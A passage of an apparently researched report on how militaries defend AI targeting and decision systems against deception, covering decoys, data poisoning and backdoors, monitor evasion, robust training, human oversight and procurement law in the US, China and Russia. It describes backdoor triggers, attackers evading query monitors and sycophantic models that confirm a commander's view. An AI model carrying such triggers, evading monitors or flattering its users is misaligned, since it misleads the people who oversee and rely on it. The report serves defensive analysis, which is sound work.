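The deceiver may not need to know whether the enemy's model or an officer made the mistake. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025), a US Army captain who trains intelligence staff, proposes that American units build false command posts to lure enemy artillery into revealing itself. Dolan would judge success by what the enemy does. The victim does need to know the cause, because retraining a model won't help if the mistake was a hurried officer's.

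### Cheap tricks and calculated attacks

These deceptions relied on ordinary objects, false signals, misleading stories or unusual movements. None of the reports describes poisoned training data or a pattern calculated to fool a particular model. The absence of such patterns is consistent with the outdoor tests, in which printed patches lost much of their effect with distance. But journalists can photograph an inflatable gun far more easily than they can discover a corrupted dataset, so the lack of reports doesn't show that calculated attacks fail in war.

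Cheap deception has a further advantage when people check the AI's work, because a good inflatable gun can fool both the model and an officer looking at the same picture. A printed patch may hide a lorry from the model but leave it obvious to the officer. The Marines' box was more like the patch, since it fooled the software but would probably not have fooled a sentry.

A convincing decoy still takes some effort. In the American exercises Dolan describes, the force playing the enemy detects a command post by its radio signals, then sends a drone to confirm the location before the artillery fires. Dolan's false command post would therefore need working radios as well as tents, vehicles and antennas. Its crew would pipe vehicle exhaust through a dummy generator to give it the right heat. Much of the rest could come from broken or surplus equipment, and the crew could operate the radios by wire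 from several hundred metres away.

More valuable equipment is harder to imitate. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would dismiss it immediately. He wanted decoys that also imitate a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. The known cases don't show how well such decoys work against current AI.

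Decoys also have to be in the right place, and each one misleads only the sensors that observe it. But a working backdoor could affect every drone that carried the same model. This gives armies a reason to keep trying calculated attacks, even though all the successes reported here came from simpler methods.

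## How does expecting attack change the design of military AI?

An army that expects attacks on its AI has to prepare for the simple tricks that have already worked and for calculated attacks that may come later. No single measure covers both. A better classifier still stops working if a bomb cuts off its electricity, and a bunker can't correct a model that has learned from false photographs. Every measure also has drawbacks, and an enemy who knows about it can look for a way around it.

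### Sensors that fail differently

One defence against decoys is to examine each object with different types of sensors. An inflatable launcher may look real in a camera image but reflect too little radar energy.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a decoy fools a camera 40 per cent of the time and a radar 30 per cent. If the two sensors fail independently, the decoy fools both only 12 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.3). A decoy that imitates a target's signature on both sensors can raise this to 30 per cent without fooling either sensor more often, because it now fools the camera whenever it fools the radar. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of real targets, requiring both to agree cuts detection to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9).

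| Rule for raising an alarm | Real targets detected | Decoys accepted, independent failures | Decoys accepted, both signatures imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Radar alone | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Either sensor | 99% | 58% | 40% |
| Both sensors | 81% | 12% | 30% |

When a decoy imitates both signatures, requiring both sensors to agree is worse than using the radar alone, because it accepts just as many decoys and misses 19 of every 100 real targets instead of 10.

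Requiring both sensors to agree also makes hiding easier, since the enemy has to defeat only one of them. If camouflage nets cut the camera's detection rate to 30 per cent, the two sensors agree on only 27 per cent of the launchers, although the radar alone would still find 90 per cent.

A better rule is to look again when the sensors disagree. In the independent case, they disagree on 18 per cent of real launchers and 46 per cent of decoys. With 20 launchers and 80 decoys in the field, about 40 objects would need a second look, which takes time and may put another drone at risk.

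An informed enemy will build decoys that work against several sensors, as the American brigade did when it paired inflatable guns with false radio signals in an exercise described by TWZ. AI may make it easier to coordinate these false signals. *Multimodal deceptive adversarial architecture for C4ISR system based on large models* (Zhang, Shen and Chen, 2025) proposes using models that handle several kinds of data in contests of deception between command systems. Similar models could plan consistent false signals or search for inconsistent ones. Even so, a decoy that works against cameras, radar and radio receivers costs more than a painted balloon, so the enemy will probably have fewer of them.

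### Training data with a recorded history

*Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) points out that American military AI is "only as good as" its inputs. Data provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it, is meant to protect those inputs. A camera can attach a digital signature to each picture it takes. Anyone who later crops or labels the picture adds a signed entry to the record. If someone alters the picture without making an entry, the signature no longer matches.

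Linking records makes tampering harder still. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College Press monograph, describes one such method, data entanglement, which computer scientists first developed so that changing one piece of data would require changing related pieces too. For example, an intruder who relabelled a lorry as a mobile radar might also have to alter linked records of its fuel deliveries and radio signals.

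Provenance records help most after investigators discover tampering. If they find a backdoor trigger in one supplier's pictures, they can remove everything from that supplier and retrain the model. But a signed photograph can still show a staged scene. If an army paints red stars on its tanks in peacetime, its rival's satellites will take authentic pictures of them, with perfect records. Strict provenance rules also shrink the training set, because many useful pictures come from the internet or from allies who keep no such records.

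One way to screen training data is to represent each picture as a set of numbers and search for examples that lie far from others with the same label. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese survey of technical research, describes a backdoor check of this general kind that can scan a million training examples quickly.

People still have to decide what to do with the examples the program flags. Suppose a million pictures include 1,000 poisoned ones, and the program catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 10,940 pictures, of which only 950 are poisoned, and misses the other 50 poisoned ones. Checking the flagged pictures takes about 91 hours at 30 seconds each. Deleting them all would be quicker, but the clean pictures among them are likely to be the unusual ones, such as a damaged tank or a new variant, and the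 model needs those to cope with surprises.

The enemy can respond by making poisoned examples look more typical. Starck and colleagues doubt that checking every image in detail is affordable. They instead recommend rules for managing data, technical controls and trained staff at every stage.

### Models that resist attack and report doubt

Robust training prepares a model for evasion attacks. For each training example, the computer first searches for the small change that would cause the largest error, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered example right:

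minimise the sum of max L(f_w(x + d), y) over every pair (x, y), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The part after "max" is the attacker's calculation, in which d is the change to the input x and ε is the largest change allowed. The trainer looks for weights w that keep the error L low even when the attacker makes the most damaging change within that limit.

This takes a lot of computation because the computer has to repeatedly work out an attack for every example. If finding the worst change takes ten rounds of calculation and adjusting the weights takes one, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. Li and colleagues report that some robust training methods need more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and that most make the model less useful in normal conditions.

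The protection is also narrow, because a model trained on faint changes may still fail against a large printed patch or an ordinary decoy. Li and colleagues describe attackers who have already adapted to other defences, for example by varying the size of their steps to get past a program that monitors for suspicious series of queries.

While a model is in use, a program can check for a backdoor by blending an incoming picture with several others and comparing the labels the model gives the blends. The labels usually vary for an ordinary picture, but tend to stay the same if a trigger controls them. Testing 20 blends takes 20 extra runs of the model, which a data centre can manage more easily than a small drone.

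Designers can also let a model decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the picture to a person, but confidence alone is a poor guide. The model that mistook a panda for a gibbon was highly confident, and the American missile-recognition program seemed far more accurate than it was. Pfaff suggests also measuring how often a model's inputs fall outside the range of its training data. He wants screens to show uncertainty without overwhelming the user.

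An enemy can exploit this caution by making many of the model's pictures look strange. Suppose a model processes 400 pictures an hour and passes 5 per cent, or 20, to an analyst who can check 30 an hour. If the enemy's smoke, nets and odd paint raise the share to 25 per cent, the analyst receives 100 an hour and must leave 70 unchecked.

An enemy who has captured a drone can also use its confidence scores to improve a disguise, by changing the disguise slightly, seeing whether the score falls, and repeating. Hiding the scores would slow him down, but Starck and colleagues acknowledge that some missions need them.

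### Varied models and secret versions

If every drone carries the same model, a disguise that fools one drone may fool them all. A force could instead spread several models across its drones, each trained by a different team on different data. Suppose a pattern computed to fool one model works against it 90 per cent of the time and against each of two others 20 per cent of the time. If each model flies on a third of the drones, the pattern works about 43 per cent of the time overall, compared with 90 per cent if every drone carried the targeted model.

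The models may be less varied than they look. If all three teams started from the same public model or bought pictures from the same supplier, their models may share the same flaw. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention American plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. Relying on one commercial model would expose many offices to the same weaknesses.

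Variety also means more models to test, repair and explain. In *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux imagines a Ukrainian artillery commander with two targeting programs from different suppliers. Both draw on the same data, more than 600,000 reports of enemy locations a month, but they recommend different targets. The commander has minutes to choose, and neither program explains its recommendation. The disagreement might be a sign of deception or an ordinary difference in design.

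An attacker's rehearsals are less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which version of a model is in use. A force can hide the model's design, training data and last update date, and can switch versions without notice. Secrecy gave little protection in RAND's small test, but calculated attacks carried over much less well between other models, so secrecy may protect more in practice.

Monitoring is less useful once the enemy has a copy of the model. Li and colleagues note that theft doesn't make a model behave abnormally, so a monitor that looks for strange behaviour won't detect it. On a network, unusual patterns of queries may reveal the theft, but the defender can't monitor the queries an enemy runs on a captured drone in a laboratory.

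Secrecy also conflicts with outside testing. Independent testers are more likely to try attacks that the developers never thought of, but each one could also leak the model. Testing is still necessary. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. One compromise is to let outsiders test a similar model trained on less sensitive data, but its weaknesses may differ from those of the real one. A small group of independent testers with security clearances and access to the real model would probably learn more. Kunertova likewise wants NATO to hide sensitive AI from its enemies without weakening accountability inside the alliance.

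### How quickly should an army retrain?

An army cannot anticipate every trick, so it also has to recover quickly. It must notice when a model fails, collect and label examples, retrain the model, test it and send it to the troops. Models used in Ukraine reportedly need changes every week.

Screening slows updates. Suppose the enemy changes its disguises every seven days, and the model is 50 per cent accurate against new disguises until it is updated and 80 per cent accurate afterwards. If an update takes two days, average accuracy over the week is about 71 per cent. If careful screening extends the update to five days, the average falls to about 59 per cent.

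Skipping the screening therefore gains almost 13 points, but it could let in poisoned data. If a poisoned update cut accuracy to 20 per cent for a whole week, the faster method would still be more accurate on average as long as fewer than a quarter of updates were poisoned. That calculation treats every week as equally important, but a backdoor that works only on the day of an invasion could do far more harm than its effect on average accuracy suggests.

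An army could run quick checks first, send the update to a few units and finish the slower checks while watching how the update performs. It would need to keep the previous version so it could switch back.

Retraining a neural network on new examples may also make it lose some of what it learned from old ones, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An enemy could exploit this by returning to earlier camouflage. Developers can include older examples in each round of training and test every update against old tricks, but both take time. Removing a backdoor is even harder. Li and colleagues found that most repair methods need extra clean data or a second model, and often can't work in real time.

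### Protecting the computers

Dispersed computing avoids reliance on a single data centre that an enemy could bomb. Suppose an army has five sites, needs any three of them, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being out of action. The system works about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if everything runs at one such site. The benefit shrinks if all five depend on the same power station or communications link, which an informed enemy would target.

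Pfaff gives another reason to process data locally, which is that sending large amounts of it to a distant computer uses scarce bandwidth and produces radio signals that the enemy can detect. But the small processors near the front can run only small models, which are often less accurate. Dispersal also makes the models harder to keep secret, because the enemy might capture any of the extra copies.

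Shielding protects electronics against microwave weapons and electromagnetic pulses. Kunertova warns that it adds cost and weight and reduces endurance, which conflicts with the trend towards cheaper weapons. The power a drone with several rotors needs to hover rises faster than its weight, so adding 200 grams of shielding to a two-kilogram drone that flies for 30 minutes would cut its flight time to about 26 minutes.

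Whether shielding drones is worth the money depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose shielding adds 20 per cent to the price of each drone, so an army can buy 100 ordinary drones or 83 shielded ones. If a microwave attack disables half of the ordinary drones or a fifth of the shielded ones, 50 ordinary drones or about 67 shielded ones survive. Without an attack, the army is better off with the 100 ordinary drones. On these figures, shielding leaves more working drones on average only if the chance of such an attack is above 50 per cent. Counting the lost flying time would raise that threshold.

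### Training users to overrule the machine

The people who use an AI system are also part of its defences, and they can fail. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in a model's training data. According to Graham and Singer in Defense One, the article proposed teaching commanders when to trust AI and when to overrule it. Simulations would include deceptions, and war games between people and machines would give officers practice in spotting bad advice. Later commentary proposed exercises in which instructors could see when officers overruled a faulty algorithm and have them explain why.

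Such training should also count how often an officer overrules correct recommendations. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and officers who overrule a wrong one always make the right choice themselves. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 good decisions. One who overrules 15 wrong recommendations and five correct ones makes 90. One who overrules 18 wrong ones and 30 correct ones makes only 68, despite catching more errors. An exercise full of decoys could train officers to overrule too often, as the third officer does.

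The timing of training also matters. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* recalls that American troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles with little training and no cleaning kits. The rifles jammed in firefights, and the troops lost trust in them. An officer who first sees a targeting program fail in battle may likewise stop using it even where it works well.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about models that change facts to suit their users. According to Liu, the newspaper called this "AI sycophancy" a "severe threat" and blamed both developers' training methods and users' feedback. It warned that a sycophantic model could distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made.

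The newspaper was worried about mistakes in general, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness. German commanders in 1944 already expected a landing at Calais. A flattering model would have given extra weight to every false radio message that supported their view, so the Allies would have needed less false evidence to deceive them. One possible safeguard is to ask the model for an assessment before telling it what the commander thinks, then have a second model argue the opposite case. This takes longer, and the second model may reason from the same false evidence.

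### Judging human and machine together

Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, argues that testing a model by itself misses much of the problem, because AI also changes how a headquarters staff works. The software sorts reports and suggests explanations, so the staff spend less time assembling a picture of the battle and more time deciding what it means. He therefore proposes judging people, software, data and procedures together, by how well the combination fits the situation it has to work in.

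He begins with an invented case in which a model detects a group of enemy armoured vehicles spread too widely for a defence but too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby. They use the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and revise their view as evidence arrives. Testing only whether the model recognised the vehicles would leave the rest of this process unexamined.

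Pfaff proposes 13 measures in three groups. The first covers how the system represents the battle, including how well it detects anomalies and shows uncertainty. The second covers its explanations, such as whether they account for the evidence and agree with what the staff already know. The third covers the quality of decisions and how the system responds to feedback. Pfaff requires the fit to be better than the enemy's, but not perfect.

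This is a more realistic test than accuracy on stored pictures, but none of the 13 measures is specifically about deliberate deception. Feedback is a particular weakness because the enemy can falsify it too. If a decoy contains fuel that burns convincingly when a missile hits it, the damage report will record a destroyed launcher, and the model may learn from that false report.

Pfaff also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. Citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, he writes that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. This is likely to be true under attack, as an invented example shows. Program A is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and its wary users catch 60 per cent of the errors, so 8 per cent of its answers are uncaught errors. Program B is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its users catch only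 10 per cent of the errors, so 1.8 per cent of its answers are uncaught errors. In ordinary use, B is much safer. But if an enemy makes both programs wrong half the time and the users keep their old habits, uncaught errors rise to 20 per cent of A's answers and 45 per cent of B's.

An army therefore shouldn't make its AI less reliable to keep people alert. It could instead mix known errors into training and warn users when the system's inputs start to look unusual.

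### Does a human check help if the data is false?

Pfaff writes that deciding whether to trust a program that identifies vehicles can be simple in concept but difficult in practice. An operator can look at the sensor data to confirm that the object is a tank. This may expose a pattern calculated to fool the program, but a good decoy fools the operator too.

The value of a human check, like that of a second sensor, depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the model. Suppose a decoy fools a model 40 per cent of the time. If an officer looks at the same picture and accepts nine out of ten of those mistakes, the decoy still succeeds 36 per cent of the time. If the officer instead relies on a patrol's report that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the model, the decoy succeeds only 12 per cent of the time.

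Designers should therefore give the person some evidence that the model hasn't used or filtered, and enough time to examine it. Someone who sees only a summary and a recommendation can check little more than whether the two agree. Advice about a future plan is even harder to check, because it can't be compared with an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

A weak check can still matter for accountability. According to Lim, *PLA Daily* has argued that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war. Pfaff sees a dilemma in assigning that responsibility. If armies hold commanders responsible for everything they should have known, commanders may avoid AI they can't fully understand. But holding them responsible only for what they could have known may make an opaque machine an excuse for human mistakes.

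### Fighting without the AI

An officer who overrules or loses the AI needs another way to work. Li and colleagues recommend that robots switch to a backup or safe mode when part of the system fails. A headquarters needs an equivalent, such as a second communications network, paper maps and a short list of targets to attack first. Kunertova stresses that people must rehearse with the secondary system, and advises against simply making a digital copy of every existing procedure.

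Using AI to reduce staff makes it harder to fall back on people if the AI fails. Pfaff cites a report that the fire support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War. Without the AI, those 20 couldn't do the work of the larger staff. They could attack fewer targets, or the army could keep more trained people than it normally needs and give up part of the saving.

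Rehearsals also take time that units could spend learning to use the AI well. The fallback procedures need testing against an enemy too, because an opponent who knows about them might try to trigger them. The opponent could feed the AI obvious falsehoods just before an attack to persuade the staff to switch it off when they most needed its speed. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance what evidence would justify switching it off, who may give the order, and how to check the system before turning it back on.

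## How does expecting attack change what militaries buy?

Extra sensors, signed data and adversarial testing cost money and delay delivery, so companies rarely supply them unless the customer requires them. Congress has told the Pentagon to require some of them. Chinese procurement notices include requests for help with parts of the same problem, but Russia publishes too little about its purchases to show whether it makes any such requests.

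### What American law requires

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon but provides no money. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act for 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but Sections 1512 and 1513 are about security.

Congress gave the secretary of defense 180 days from 18 December 2025 to put in place a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address seven threats: tampering with a model, copying it (extraction), prompting it to break its safety rules (jailbreaking), prompt injection, data leaks, attacks through suppliers, and "serialization" attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model.

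The list omits decoys, camouflage and calculated patterns, although decoys and disguises account for most of the known successes against military AI. The list is not exhaustive, and the policy must also set testing standards that keep systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A broad reading of that phrase could cover deception, but "unauthorized" is a poor fit for decoys, since an enemy needs no authorization to put an inflatable launcher on its own land. Congress seems to have been thinking more about network intruders than about objects in front of a camera.

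AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and disloyal insiders, among other risks, and then to change the Pentagon's contract rules so that companies must follow it. The rules will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon, and will protect a model's weights, code and training data as well as the software that evaluates it. The most capable systems must get protection similar to that of the government's own national security computers.

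Congress also told the secretary to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits when setting these requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* that Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rules. The secretary only had to report progress by 16 June 2026.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
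|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1512 | AI security policy by 16 June 2026, and a report to Congress by 31 August | In force, both deadlines past |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | Security framework, then contract rules | In force, no deadline for either |
| 2026 act, section 1532 | Removal of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its affiliates within 30 days | In force, deadline past |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems | In force, due by 2028 |
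| Act for 2027 | Includes a trial of software that monitors the security of AI data | Final text released on 8 December, not yet passed |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy or the August report, so outsiders can't tell how it interpreted the list of threats. It agrees with Congress in principle. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes the words "employed securely", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

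### A certification scheme on hold

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the section 1513 framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC began with a provision in the act for 2020 and took more than five years to reach contracts.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's next phase, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). From 10 November, that phase would have required contractors handling such information to have a certificate from an outside assessor. In a memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in new suppliers quickly. She said high costs and a shortage of assessors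 were driving small and innovative firms away from defence work. The Pentagon gave itself 60 days to review the programme, and near the end of that period officials were still going through comments from industry, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

Contractors must still assess themselves against 110 security controls, and the government can prosecute those who lie. This deters fraud better than it finds weaknesses, because a company that doesn't know how to look for a backdoor can truthfully report that it hasn't found one. The controls protect a contractor's computers rather than test its models, so a firm could meet all 110 and still deliver a model that mistakes a balloon for a tank.

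The suspension doesn't cancel section 1513, and the Pentagon could write separate rules for AI. But the suspension shows what happened when a security requirement reduced the number of suppliers. The Pentagon can issue guidance on buying AI when it wants to. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports an October 2026 memo to acquisition leaders on carrying out President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI.

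### Proposals for 2027

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme for recording and fixing failures and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI, from development to use in the field. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and notes that it would protect people who disclose problems, though many details were vague. Such records could help the Pentagon tell whether a failure was caused by deception of the model, a careless operator or a broken radio link.

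The same draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would also have the Pentagon create a "rapid deployment framework" to approve new models and put them into use faster. The two proposals can work together if the reports reach the people who approve the models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for software that automatically checks how well AI systems protect their data, and a section on hardening weapons against cyberattack. The subcommittee's version of that section would have added at least three weapons to a trial of near-instant monitoring for intrusions. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions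 in the House and Senate*). The House armed services committee released the final text on 8 December, while the two chambers still disagreed about which other laws to attach (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The clearest American requirement that systems resist deception predates these laws and applies to weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires tests to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Those countermeasures include decoys and camouflage. The 2023 version of the directive also requires further testing when developers change a system after its main operational test, which is a heavy burden if models need changes every week.

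The directive was written for weapons, which do not include programs that only recommend targets to an officer. The House subcommittee wanted the Pentagon to extend its policies to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. It also wanted rules for "rapid revalidation", which would presumably let testers approve an updated model without testing it from scratch.

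This kind of requirement depends on testers who can act as an adaptive enemy and are independent of the programme they are testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The armed services still have their own test agencies, so testing did not stop. But a smaller office can examine fewer test plans closely, and it is easy to write a weak test plan for AI, such as one without decoys, which a model could pass even if decoys would fool it.

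The final text of the 2027 act has one section on the office's deputy directors and the release of its annual reports, and another on an alternative testing route for some programmes. Neither section would by itself restore the lost staff.

American research agencies took up the technical problem well before Congress did. In 2019 DARPA started a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to look for defences against whole classes of attack instead of single known patterns. It produced public tools that developers can use to attack their own models. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, began TrojAI the same year to find backdoors in finished models. NIST gave competing teams collections of models, some clean and some with hidden triggers, and scored how well their software distinguished the two kinds. DARPA's SABER programme, announced in 2025, is meant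 to build a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions to find out which attacks matter outside the laboratory.

SABER comes closest to what a buyer needs, but all three are research programmes. A programme manager can ignore their tools unless a contract or test plan requires them. Section 1513 could lead to such a requirement, but it has no deadline.

### The supplier as a point of attack

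An enemy who can't break into a military network may find it easier to break into the company that supplies the military's AI models. The supplier holds the weights, training data and code, and it sends out the updates, so one intrusion could reach every unit that uses the model. Suppliers also rely on other companies, such as the makers of ready-made models.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, as well as any sabotage, theft or unauthorized access. They would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and serious flaws or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that the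 matter was serious. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

The threshold would cover the largest AI companies, four of which signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. A small firm that makes target-recognition software for drones would fall below it unless the firm had a very large contract. But an enemy might prefer to attack the small firm, which probably has weaker security and whose model is used more directly in the weapon.

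An enemy could also gain access by owning part of a supplier. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed requiring firms with unclassified contracts or subcontracts of at least $5 million to disclose foreign ownership and influence. The law firm Pillsbury reports an estimate that this would affect more than 37,000 entities, nearly 20 times as many as before. The draft rule carries out a provision of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 and came more than six years after the act passed.

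Congress dealt with Chinese models more directly. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and bars contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work without a waiver. The ban is hard to enforce because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A subcontractor can adapt a published model, rename it and sell it on, and the main contractor may never know. Congress acknowledged some of this difficulty in section 1512, which requires the August report to cover unauthorized as well as authorized software.

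The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also spoke about suppliers' duties on 4 June 2026, telling companies "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael worried that an enemy could use commercial models such as Anthropic's Mythos as cyber weapons, which has little to do with tampering with the Pentagon's own models.

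### The Anthropic case

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the alleged danger came from the supplier. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to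 rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither ruling was about an enemy corrupting Claude. A supplier can disrupt an armed force that depends on its model by limiting what the model will do or by no longer providing it, and American commanders had used Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign. But a supplier acts openly, and the customer can negotiate, sue or go elsewhere, while an enemy who plants a backdoor tries to keep it hidden.

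| Who acts | What could happen to the model | The buyer's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy who breaks into the supplier | Theft of the weights, or a planted backdoor | Security rules and incident reports |
| An employee working for an enemy | The same, by someone with permission to be there | Limits on access and checks on staff |
| A company under a rival government's influence | Hidden behaviour or leaked data | A ban, or inspection before use |
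| The supplier on its own account | Refusals, restrictions or unwanted changes | Contract terms, a second supplier, or a copy under the buyer's control |

Running a copy that the supplier can't alter helps with the last problem and to some extent the first, since an intruder could no longer reach the model through a routine update, but repairs arrive more slowly. The Pentagon has also looked for other suppliers. In May 2026 it made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Having more suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but gives an enemy more companies to break into.

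### What the PLA asks for

The best public evidence on Chinese buying comes from the PLA's requests for bids. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, sensing, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly set aside robots, vehicles and training.

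Several requests show that the PLA expects to meet concealment and interference. One was for better recognition of camouflaged personnel. Others were for ways to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, or for algorithms to counteract enemy jamming. Many were for software that combines cameras, radar, infrared and other sensors, which the PLA would have good reason to want even against an enemy that never uses decoys.

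The PLA also wants to detect forgeries. One request for deepfake detection called for four separate detection models and three sets of test data, which makes sense if the buyer expects forgers to learn how to beat any single model. Requests for facial recognition at military bases mentioned "anti-spoofing" features and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. The PLA is therefore seeking systems that resist evasion, but these ones are for screening videos and guarding gates. Detecting a photograph held up to a camera is easier than detecting a well-made decoy from a drone.

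On the offensive side, the PLA asked for a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, tools to detect and disrupt satellite signals, and a system for making deepfakes from a collection of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. One request for "active" cyber defence included honeypots, decoy computers that lure intruders so the defender can study them. Honeypots deceive human hackers, and perhaps their software, but the description includes nothing about an enemy's AI models.

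None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe seems to be for testing a targeting model against poisoned data or calculated patterns, or for attacking a foreign model in those ways. Some are for tools to detect "cyber backdoors", but these appear among requests about network security, so the term probably refers to ordinary intrusions. This is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the collection contains no classified documents and an army would be unwise to publicly request help poisoning American data. The requests also end in December 2024, five months before *PLA Daily* printed its plan for attacking enemy AI, so they can't show whether anyone acted on it.

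Most of the requests for bids had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which left little time for adversarial testing. But Probasco and colleagues read these as experiments from which the PLA expects little, and an experiment can be fragile without doing any harm. The PLA would need to test a prototype more severely before giving it to troops, and requests for bids do not show whether it does.

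Chinese specialists have told the PLA that expecting attack should change what it buys. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared that it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops, and some added that it might fight badly. They also doubted that the PLA could keep its networks secure and its communications working in a major war.

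Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as signs of current weaknesses. This is reasonable but may exaggerate the problem, since specialists also recommend improvements to things that work. The articles are written for other Chinese experts, so disinformation is unlikely. They show that some of the PLA's advisers want reliable AI, but not whether its purchasing officers follow their advice.

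### Where the Russian evidence runs out

Russia classifies much of its military spending, and there is no public collection of Russian tenders comparable to CSET's collection of Chinese tenders. Neither the defence ministry's 2022 concept for using AI nor the journal articles on AI's risks show what the ministry requires from the companies that build its AI.

It is hard to tell from the equipment seen in Ukraine whether Russian officials expect attacks on their own AI models, or whether they have decided to accept the risk. The equipment is consistent with a preference for decoys and jammers, but Russia would want both against drones flown by human pilots, and it was buying jammers long before its opponents had AI worth attacking.

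### Do buyers want reliability or speed?

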